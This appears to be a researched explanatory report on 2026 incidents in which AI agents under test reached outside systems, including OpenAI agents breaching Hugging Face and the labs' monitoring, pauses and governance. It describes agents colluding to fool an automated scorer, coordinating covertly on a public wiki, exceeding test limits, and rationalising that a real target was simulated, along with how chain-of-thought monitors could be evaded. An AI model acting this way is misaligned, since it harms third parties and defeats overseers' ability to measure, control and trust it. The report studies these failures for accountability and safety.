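OpenAI did discover misbehaviour internally, as it said in July, but what it found was an attack on itself. It needed information from Hugging Face to connect that activity with the earlier break-in. California's wording understates what OpenAI found on its own. OpenAI found a serious compromise on 5 July and knew on 19 July that its agents were out of bounds, before its staff compared findings with Hugging Face.

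The accounts agree that OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert that exposed the agents came six days after Hugging Face had cut them off. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone after 13 July, the company might have taken even longer to learn what they had done.

Stopping the agents also took time. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert on 19 July.

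OpenAI told the public one day after making the connection. The title of its announcement described a partnership with Hugging Face to address a security incident. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The early warnings became fully public only when the technical report appeared five weeks later. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that even in that report, OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

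### Why were the safeguards off?

These agents lacked protections that OpenAI's public products have, including classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous activity), standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI ran the evaluation without classifiers to estimate the models' "maximal cyber capabilities".

This is a reasonable aim, because a lab has to know what a model can do without protection before it can decide how much protection the model needs. Suppose a model can solve 60 tasks out of 100, but a classifier blocks 50 of the 60 solutions. The protected model would score 10, and researchers might conclude that it was fairly harmless. But a criminal who got around the classifier or stole the model's weights would have a far more dangerous tool than that score implied.

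But this argument applies only to safeguards that keep the model from doing its assigned task. A monitor that watches the agent and alerts staff does not change the agent's score. OpenAI already had such monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important.

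OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident. But even a mediocre monitor would have given staff another chance to intervene without affecting the measurement.

Instructions are a harder case because they might affect performance. OpenAI later found that agents on ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. If those additions also made the agents worse at legitimate tasks, researchers would have a reason to leave them out. However, telling an agent to attack only its assigned target would not necessarily make it worse at attacking that target. Researchers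 could run the evaluation with and without that instruction and compare the scores. Without the original instructions, outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI set that limit.

The lack of supervision also undermined the measurement. OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Forlini, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had a way to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it as the test's creators intended.

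Most of the agents' remaining effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into making those answers look legitimate. The agents were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the attack could not have improved their results. The scorer would have counted the false solutions as successes unless staff had noticed and removed them. An unmonitored test could therefore have overstated the capability OpenAI wanted to measure, which was a reason to monitor the agents more closely.

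### A model that was never meant for release

In its first account, OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". A week later, it corrected this to an internal research prototype "never intended for public release". The correction may have reassured customers who worried about the next product, but many of the usual checks did not apply to such a prototype.

Labs and regulators often tie their checks to release. Labs publish system cards at launch and add protections to the version that customers will use. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure those models and report serious incidents. Those duties begin when a company places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, and the main model in this attack never reached the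 market.

Checks tied to a model's release can come too late if the model can break out of its test environment and affect the public before launch. An unreleased model may even be more dangerous than a released one, because researchers are still finding out what it can do. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, both of which helped the attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also unsafe in this setting, even though it was a released model. Customers used a version with protections, but the agents in the evaluation ran it with fewer safeguards. Some of these agents took part in the break-in, and one copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a publicly readable dataset. The risk to third parties depended on each model's capabilities and how OpenAI ran it, regardless of whether the public had access.

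Researchers produce many experimental versions of a model and discard most of them, so a lab could reasonably argue that it cannot put every version through all its pre-launch checks. Some checks could instead depend on a model's capability and access. A weak model without tools might need little supervision, while a strong hacking model with a possible path to the internet should have a lot, even if it exists for only a week.

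OpenAI has since moved in that direction. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour). It also plans to test the behaviour of models that it uses only internally, including those that help train other models, because their bad behaviour could otherwise be passed on to a product.

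### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI called the attack unprecedented. California calls it "entirely foreseeable". Each is answering a different question.

Nobody seems to have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate to break into Hugging Face. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI had tested the environment before using it. Even Delangue told an interviewer the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

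But OpenAI could have seen the danger without predicting the victim or the method. By the end of May, some of its staff knew that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. By 5 July, responders knew that agents could take control of an internal system. The company was also using an evaluation that rewards agents for finding flaws in software, so it should have expected them to find flaws in the software around them.

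The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported shortly after the attack that METR had documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving, across all major AI companies. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that California is singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it also makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

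The May observation may have been one oddity among many, so its importance may be clear only in hindsight. The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse in this way, because responders had identified the cause and someone had considered whether to stop. The restart looks careless even without much hindsight, because by 7 July the company had found and repaired a serious compromise.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The blog post's wording is more candid, and the chronology supports it.

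The normalization of deviance, Vaughan's term for how organisations grow used to warnings, explains only part of what happened. It best fits the decision on 27 June, when agents were breaking the rule meant to keep them apart, no disaster had followed, and staff judged that the run could continue. The restart resembles an episode at NASA, where engineers came to believe they had fixed the shuttle's seals.

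However, if OpenAI's account is right, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know what their colleagues had seen in May and June, so they could not have grown used to those warnings. Their ignorance and the episode's length, only about six weeks, suggest a failure of communication more than years of accumulated tolerance. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know why the on-call staff advised against a stop and how many similar alerts they had already dismissed.

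METR and Redwood's investigation concentrated on the agents' behaviour and was not designed to answer those questions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, starting on the day the evaluations resumed. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the staff decisions in May, June and early July.

More broadly, California blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. No court has tested these claims yet. The chronology shows that people continued when they should have stopped, but not whether they were under commercial pressure, badly informed or too confident in their repairs.

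In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI defended its conduct since the attack, pointing out that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Those are real steps, and the technical report it published contains much of the evidence that OpenAI's critics now use. But California's main complaint is about how OpenAI ran the tests, rather than how it behaved after the attack.

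### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first had to shut everything down, and this was slow. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and severely restricted the research network's access to the outside. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but six days later they found another version and shut it down. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its defences, and it is now building tools to halt a whole category of evaluations at once.

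The longer-term remedies include stronger isolation, with separate layers of protection so that a single flaw is not enough for a model to escape. OpenAI is also changing its training so that models learn to stop or ask for help when a task appears impossible. This addresses one cause of the attack, but it will work only if models can learn to tell impossible tasks from difficult ones.

The most important change to how people make decisions is a 30-minute rule. When monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty must investigate, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought a stop was necessary, whereas the new rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

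OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. If it follows them, the leaders deciding on the next restart should know what other teams have seen. The promise suggests that the company lacked clear enough rules on these matters before July, even though it was already testing whether its models could break into computers.

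One weakness of these remedies is that the monitors rely heavily on what models write in their chain of thought, so a model that hid its reasoning would be harder to catch. In this incident the agents were very open there, even about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the records its monitors read.

The new rule's other weak point is that someone has to decide which alerts count as severe. The alert on 27 June was genuine, and responders correctly traced it to the evaluation. The new rule would have required them to pause the run only if OpenAI had already classed secret messages between agents as severe.

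## How often have other AI tests touched outside systems, and how soon were the owners told?

Two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, began searching its own test records for similar cases and had found three by the next day. Over the following months, OpenAI, Meta, Google and a British government institute all acknowledged that their agents had reached third parties too. Nobody can yet say how often this happens, because there is no reliable count of the tests that went well. In the cases with known dates, testers took from a few days to about three months to tell the owners.

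### Tests that reached the internet by mistake

Most of the known break-ins happened in evaluations involving Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv that builds and helps run security tests for several labs. The usual exercise was capture the flag, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular.

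In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. A newer model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. A third model, which Anthropic used only internally, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

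OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test, again because the test's fictional company shared its name with a real one. Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. On 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google said the model had stopped each time and had done no harm. *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a post on the independent blog Tech Trenches, attributes the breaches of four of the nine companies to Anthropic, because a later search found another case, from January.

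"By mistake" may be too simple. A source told Axios (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026) that the test environments had internet access to make the results realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, someone may have wanted the connection while the lab believed there was none. Either way, each lab ran a model trained in hacking without properly checking the environment's connections.

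### Tests deliberately run on the live internet

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and be tested under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test, aimed at real people and organisations.

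In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI staff ended all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in The Indian Express' *After incidents involving AI agents* that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly", which is true only of the response after the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit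 that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would have been an obvious time to do so.

Anthropic also ran a much more mundane test on the live internet, in which it had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings, and Claude submitted a false homicide tip there on 18 July. Police told reporters that the site had marked the tip as spam and that it never reached an investigator, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. They found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems.

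The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* describes a related case, in which Claude sent forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Tests like these can go wrong without any hacking, because anyone can fill in a web form. A lab that picks pages at random has not asked their owners for permission, but it could still have excluded police sites or blocked the agent from submitting anything.

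### OpenAI's research agents

Several OpenAI cases do not fit neatly into either group. The agents were gathering information from websites, so some outside contact was presumably intended, but they did much more than read public pages.

The most serious case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an agent had accessed non-public files in the Medicare statistics database and written files to an internal server, according to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat*. Transluce, an independent lab that studies AI systems, also reported attempts to extract data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and from a digital library at the University of New Mexico.

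On Wikipedia and its sister projects, the agents mostly made test edits that ordinary readers would not see. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) also reports a few potentially malicious changes to a citation tool and failed attempts to compromise a note-taking service. The agents sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. OpenAI had not verified the connection to the outage when Gulf News reported the foundation's findings in *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

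According to a timeline summarised by Willison, OpenAI's agents began posting on a small German wiki for programmers on 24 May, using it as a message board. A volunteer moderator started cleaning up on 2 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees had known for weeks and complained of pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. The company conceded that it needed to be more transparent about such incidents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

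OpenAI's agents have also exposed information by publishing it. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that one agent posted a secret access key on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, while trying to obtain another team's work. Others posted 53 user-uploaded images to public hosting sites. AI Central notes that OpenAI cannot tell those users because it cannot link the images to their accounts.

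### How long did the owners wait?

| Case | Event | Discovery by the tester | Notice to the owner | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Irregular tests (earliest of the first three cases) | April | 24 July | 27 July | 88–117 days |
| Google, Irregular test | May | By late July | By 18 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Meta, Irregular tests | Unclear | By late July | Unclear | Unclear |
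| OpenAI, German wiki | May to July | Unclear | Public statement, 5 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Wikimedia | May, for the outage | Unclear | Wikimedia found it by its own investigation | None |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | June or August (accounts differ) | 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| AISI, GitHub | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 10 days at most |

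The "late July" dates come from Irregular, which told Tech Trenches' source that it had notified all the relevant labs by then. Anthropic sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July but had still not reached one of them three days later, so the longest wait may have been longer than the table shows.

The delay in Philadelphia lasted 81 days, mainly because Anthropic had not noticed the tip. It took 72 days to discover it and another nine to disclose it. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and complained about both parts. Nine days was still slow for Anthropic, which in July had taken only three to contact the owners of systems its models had broken into.

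Sources disagree about how long OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare activity after discovering it. AI Central says that the company gave notice three months after detecting the activity, which would mean that it knew almost from the start. Other accounts date the discovery to August. In that case OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days, which is still poor but much shorter than three months.

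These delays are not unusual by the standards of computer security. Organisations took an average of 181 days to identify a breach in 2025, according to an IBM figure cited by Tech Trenches. But the comparison is generous to the labs, because a lab can read a transcript of what its own agent did, while a hacked company has to look for an intruder who is trying to hide.

The owners usually had no way to find out unless someone told them. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed the break-in, and the Philadelphia police learned of the tip from Anthropic. Until they know, owners cannot replace stolen credentials or check what else an agent left behind. Wikimedia investigated by itself, but complained about how much effort it took to find the activity and identify who was responsible, and a smaller site might not have managed it.

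Google notified the three companies and US federal authorities but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the model had stopped without doing harm. This probably made little difference to the other labs' safety, since Irregular had already warned them, but it meant that the public count of affected companies was three too low for several weeks.

### What the count can show

The disclosed cases show that agents in tests have reached third parties at several organisations. They don't reliably show which lab is the most careful, because a lab that searches thoroughly will find more cases to disclose. Anthropic found its January case only after reviewing about 481 million transcripts. A lab with no disclosures may have run safer tests, or may not have looked. Outsiders also played a large part in making cases public. Reuters exposed the German wiki case, Wikimedia investigated its own sites,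 and Google confirmed its break-ins in response to a newspaper.

Disclosure dates can also make the problem seem to be growing faster than it is. Four labs reported break-ins between 30 July and 18 September, but Tech Trenches points out that the same fault enabled all of them and came to light on four different dates. Lowery (2026), in *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns*, sees a wider gap in governance. Both readings can be true, because four labs relying on the same contractor without checking the network is itself a failure of governance.

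People also disagree on what to count. AISI's case, for example, could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database listed 30 incidents since 2022, according to ITWeb, while ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. Both figures could be accurate if the database counts events that became public and the labs count every transcript in which an agent did something it should not have.

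Automated databases also introduce errors. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has at least three entries on the 2026 German wiki event, each with an AI-generated summary. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the event in spring 2024, and its *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the event with the attack on Hugging Face. Adding up the entries would count one event several times and spread it over three years.

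Calculating a rate requires the total number of tests as well as a complete list of incidents. Anthropic and AISI have published totals for particular sets of runs, and the resulting rates vary enormously.

| Set of runs | Total runs | Runs with harmful or unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 21% |
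| Anthropic's replication with Mythos 5 | 150 | About 123 | 82% |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Anthropic recreated the capture-the-flag situation under controlled conditions to see whether Mythos 5 would misbehave again. Tech Trenches reports that it did in 82% of runs. This result shows how the model tends to act in that situation, but does not measure how often the situation arises. The July review comes closer to measuring that, since it covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. However, it probably included many runs in which the model never found a connection or had no reason to use one, and it would have missed any harm that the reviewers failed to recognise.

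AISI's 8% is also hard to generalise. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the 10 runs were not independent. The exercise was unusually hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules.

Even at the low rate in Anthropic's July review, about one run in 23,500, a lab that ran a million similar tests would expect about 43 to reach somebody else's system. To judge the risk, outsiders would need to know how many runs each lab does with a possible path to the internet, how many of those it has searched, and what it was searching for.

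### Misaligned models or neglected security?

There is a serious dispute about what caused these incidents. One explanation is misalignment, meaning a model's goals or habits differ from what its developers intended. The other is that the labs neglected ordinary computer security.

In October, CSO Online interviewed about half a dozen security professionals who favoured the second explanation. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post about that article, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who said the agents reached Hugging Face because someone had misconfigured their containment, not because they were "super smart". Dan Wallach of the research organisation RAND said the break-in "went on for days, and nobody noticed". The professionals also complained that labs treat security as a branch of AI safety, consider themselves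 the leading experts in it, and ignore people who have spent decades isolating dangerous software.

Wallach's example of better practice was Mistral, a French lab, which said in October that its Large 4 model had tried to operate outside its test environment and that the company had cut the model off. Smaller security firms had also run into the problem before. Evan Peña, a co-founder of the security startup Armadin, said in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that an agent had tried to break out of one of the company's basic exercises, and that the company had to learn to add guardrails and rules of engagement.

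Neglected security explains the Irregular cases well. Anthropic says that its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the fault. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Neglected security explains the Hugging Face attack less well, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, although OpenAI also neglected a basic precaution by failing to monitor them.

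But neglected security cannot explain why models with the same access behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models never did in 44 runs. The numbers are small and the runs were not independent, but it is hard to attribute the differences to the network, which was open to every model.

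Anthropic itself has moved towards this view. Its September assessment, which Tech Trenches summarises, found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were already doing, and kept pursuing a task even when this led to harm. After the Philadelphia case, the company described a similar habit, which it calls "persistence", of working around a restriction instead of stopping.

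So the incidents required both a way out of the network and a model that would use it. A sealed network would have protected the outside companies from any model, and even on an open network, a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would have done much less damage. Labs can seal a network now but do not yet know how to train a model that reliably stops, which is a good reason to fix the security first. Sancho (2026), in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, likewise wants security teams to concentrate on what agents can access and are permitted to do.

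This remedy has limits because AISI's agents needed some internet access. The institute is therefore building controls that restrict access more precisely, along with a monitor that can block an action as it happens. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. Better instructions take little effort and may also help. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access. The old wording became false as soon as someone misconfigured the network, and it gave the model a reason to treat real companies as simulated.

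Either explanation can also benefit a lab, because blaming the model's behaviour can make the product sound powerful and blaming the configuration can shift responsibility to a contractor. Anthropic at least wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

### Does the coverage exaggerate small harms?

AI Central argues that the recent incidents look less serious when examined one at a time. A spam filter caught the false murder tip. Wikimedia lost no data, and its ordinary readers saw none of the edits. On this view, journalists cover AI incidents as they cover plane crashes, reporting each rare failure and never the huge number of uneventful runs, so the public gets a distorted picture of the risk. Some security practitioners are harsher. One told Axios that the labs' own "fear-mongering" was causing a "collective eye roll" in the profession.

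The known damage is mostly modest. Apart from the Hugging Face incident, the worst was stolen credentials, a few hundred rows of a company's data, access to non-public government files and possibly a partial outage. The word "rogue" is often misleading, since many of these agents were attempting the task their testers had set, which was to break into something.

Small harm is weaker evidence of small risk when defences outside the organisation running the test prevented greater harm. A maintainer rejected the malicious code, the software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package, and a filter stopped the false tip. A convincing tip that got through could have wasted detectives' time or misled a victim's family. Damage reports also leave out the burden on the people who clean up. Wikimedia, which relies heavily on volunteers, warned against letting such behaviour become the "new normal".

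The comparison with plane crashes is unfavorable to the labs in one respect, because airlines can use the public count of flights to show that crashes are rare. AI Central contrasts the alarming coverage with the "statistical reality", but nobody outside the labs knows what that reality is without the number of test runs and a thorough search of them.

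## Who inside a company can stop an experiment?

The staff running an experiment can usually end it themselves, as AISI's staff did within an hour of the alert in July 2026. It is less clear who can stop an experiment when they want to continue, but at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, that power belongs mainly to senior managers. The companies' safety frameworks also cover the approval of releases in much more detail than the approval of training runs or evaluations.

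### Who reviews and who decides

OpenAI's internal reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. A model rated "High", for example in cybersecurity, could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must reduce that risk sufficiently before release. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

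OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive or his delegate makes the decision.

OpenAI's board can intervene through its Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 OpenAI gave this committee the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices based on internal*. The chair was then Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were a retired general, the head of Quora and a former Sony executive. They were independent of OpenAI's management, but their new power applied to releases.

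| Company | Who reviews the risk | Who decides | Main rule that applies before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can delay a release | "Critical" models need safeguards during development |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who report to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board | Training pauses if security is inadequate |
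| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | The same councils | Some large internal deployments need a safety review |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Development pauses if Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough |

Google DeepMind's councils are unusual because they approve plans as well as giving advice, but they are still part of the company. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab, has led one of them, the AGI Safety Council.

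METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Nine of them set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All four companies in the table set both. Anthropic has since changed its policy, and Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

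A company halts work when it judges its own safeguards insufficient, so these conditions are only as strict as the people who apply them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 edition, welcomes the attention to misaligned models in internal deployment but makes a similar complaint, that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

Capability thresholds can also trigger a review too late. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model. Its agents had entered Hugging Face nearly four weeks earlier and had caused damage without an official "Critical" rating.

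### The Bing test in India

A review board can have the power to stop an experiment and still have no effect if a team starts without asking it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, that was supposed to give approval before either company released a sufficiently capable model. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing on users in India that included results from an early version of GPT-4, months before that model's public launch. The board had not approved the test.

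The public learned of this in June 2024 from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had skipped the board, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it heard that Bing was behaving strangely. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft looked into the matter again and confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of GPT-4. It also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but said the board had approved it later.

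The first denial may have been an honest mistake. If so, Microsoft's spokesman could not easily find out which model the company had tested on the public a year and a half earlier, which would make such tests hard to supervise well.

OpenAI's directors were not properly informed either. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that the independent directors learned of the missing approval by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Management had not brought it up during the meeting.

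Microsoft's test was small, and nobody has shown that it seriously hurt anyone. But approving it later could not protect the people already in it, and may have taught other teams that they could ask for approval afterwards. A technical control would have been harder to bypass. If Microsoft's engineers had needed a key from the board to connect the model to Bing, they could not have accidentally started the test without its approval.

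### When companies did stop

A capability threshold had some effect on how OpenAI handled Astra. Reuters reported that when the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in the model, it also paused internal Astra work that did not meet its stricter controls.

Larger pauses followed at OpenAI, which said on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. That run started again on 28 August, according to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI evidently kept preparing to sell Astra, since it began giving customers access on 3 September.

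The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no date. It also shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. By November it had released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause did not delay its products for long.

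On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations, the kind in which its models had broken into other companies, and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its other work continued, and it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

The pauses set the companies back, because a large training run ties up expensive computers and a delay can help competitors. They also weaken the claim that no lab will slow down voluntarily. However, most of the pauses came after agents had reached outside systems, and the companies decided what to pause and when it was safe to resume. Outsiders cannot tell how much work stopped without knowing how much was under way.

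### Do models run with fewer safeguards inside companies?

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington on 29 September that labs often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Chan added that these models may have had little safety testing, and he suspected that the evaluations labs publish before a release do not represent how the models are used.

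Chan said missing safeguards were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" but did not say which ones. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack is a clear example. Anthropic's models also lacked the monitoring and classifiers used in the public versions when they broke into three companies.

But these were evaluations, which do not show how often employees use unprotected models for everyday work. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's coding agents before the attack. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that by November the company was applying controls to internal use of GPT-6.2 that resembled those for customers. Chan and Manning are well placed to hear about internal practice, since they co-authored a recent paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. Still, "often" is their impression, and nobody has published a figure.

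A safeguard may not work even when it is switched on. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August and found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

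### What can the embedded evaluators do?

That review was a trial of embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work inside a company and see unpublished material. On 12 September Altman promised such researchers "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. The four are METR and Transluce, along with Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

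| Evaluator | Main question | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Agreed models, code, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
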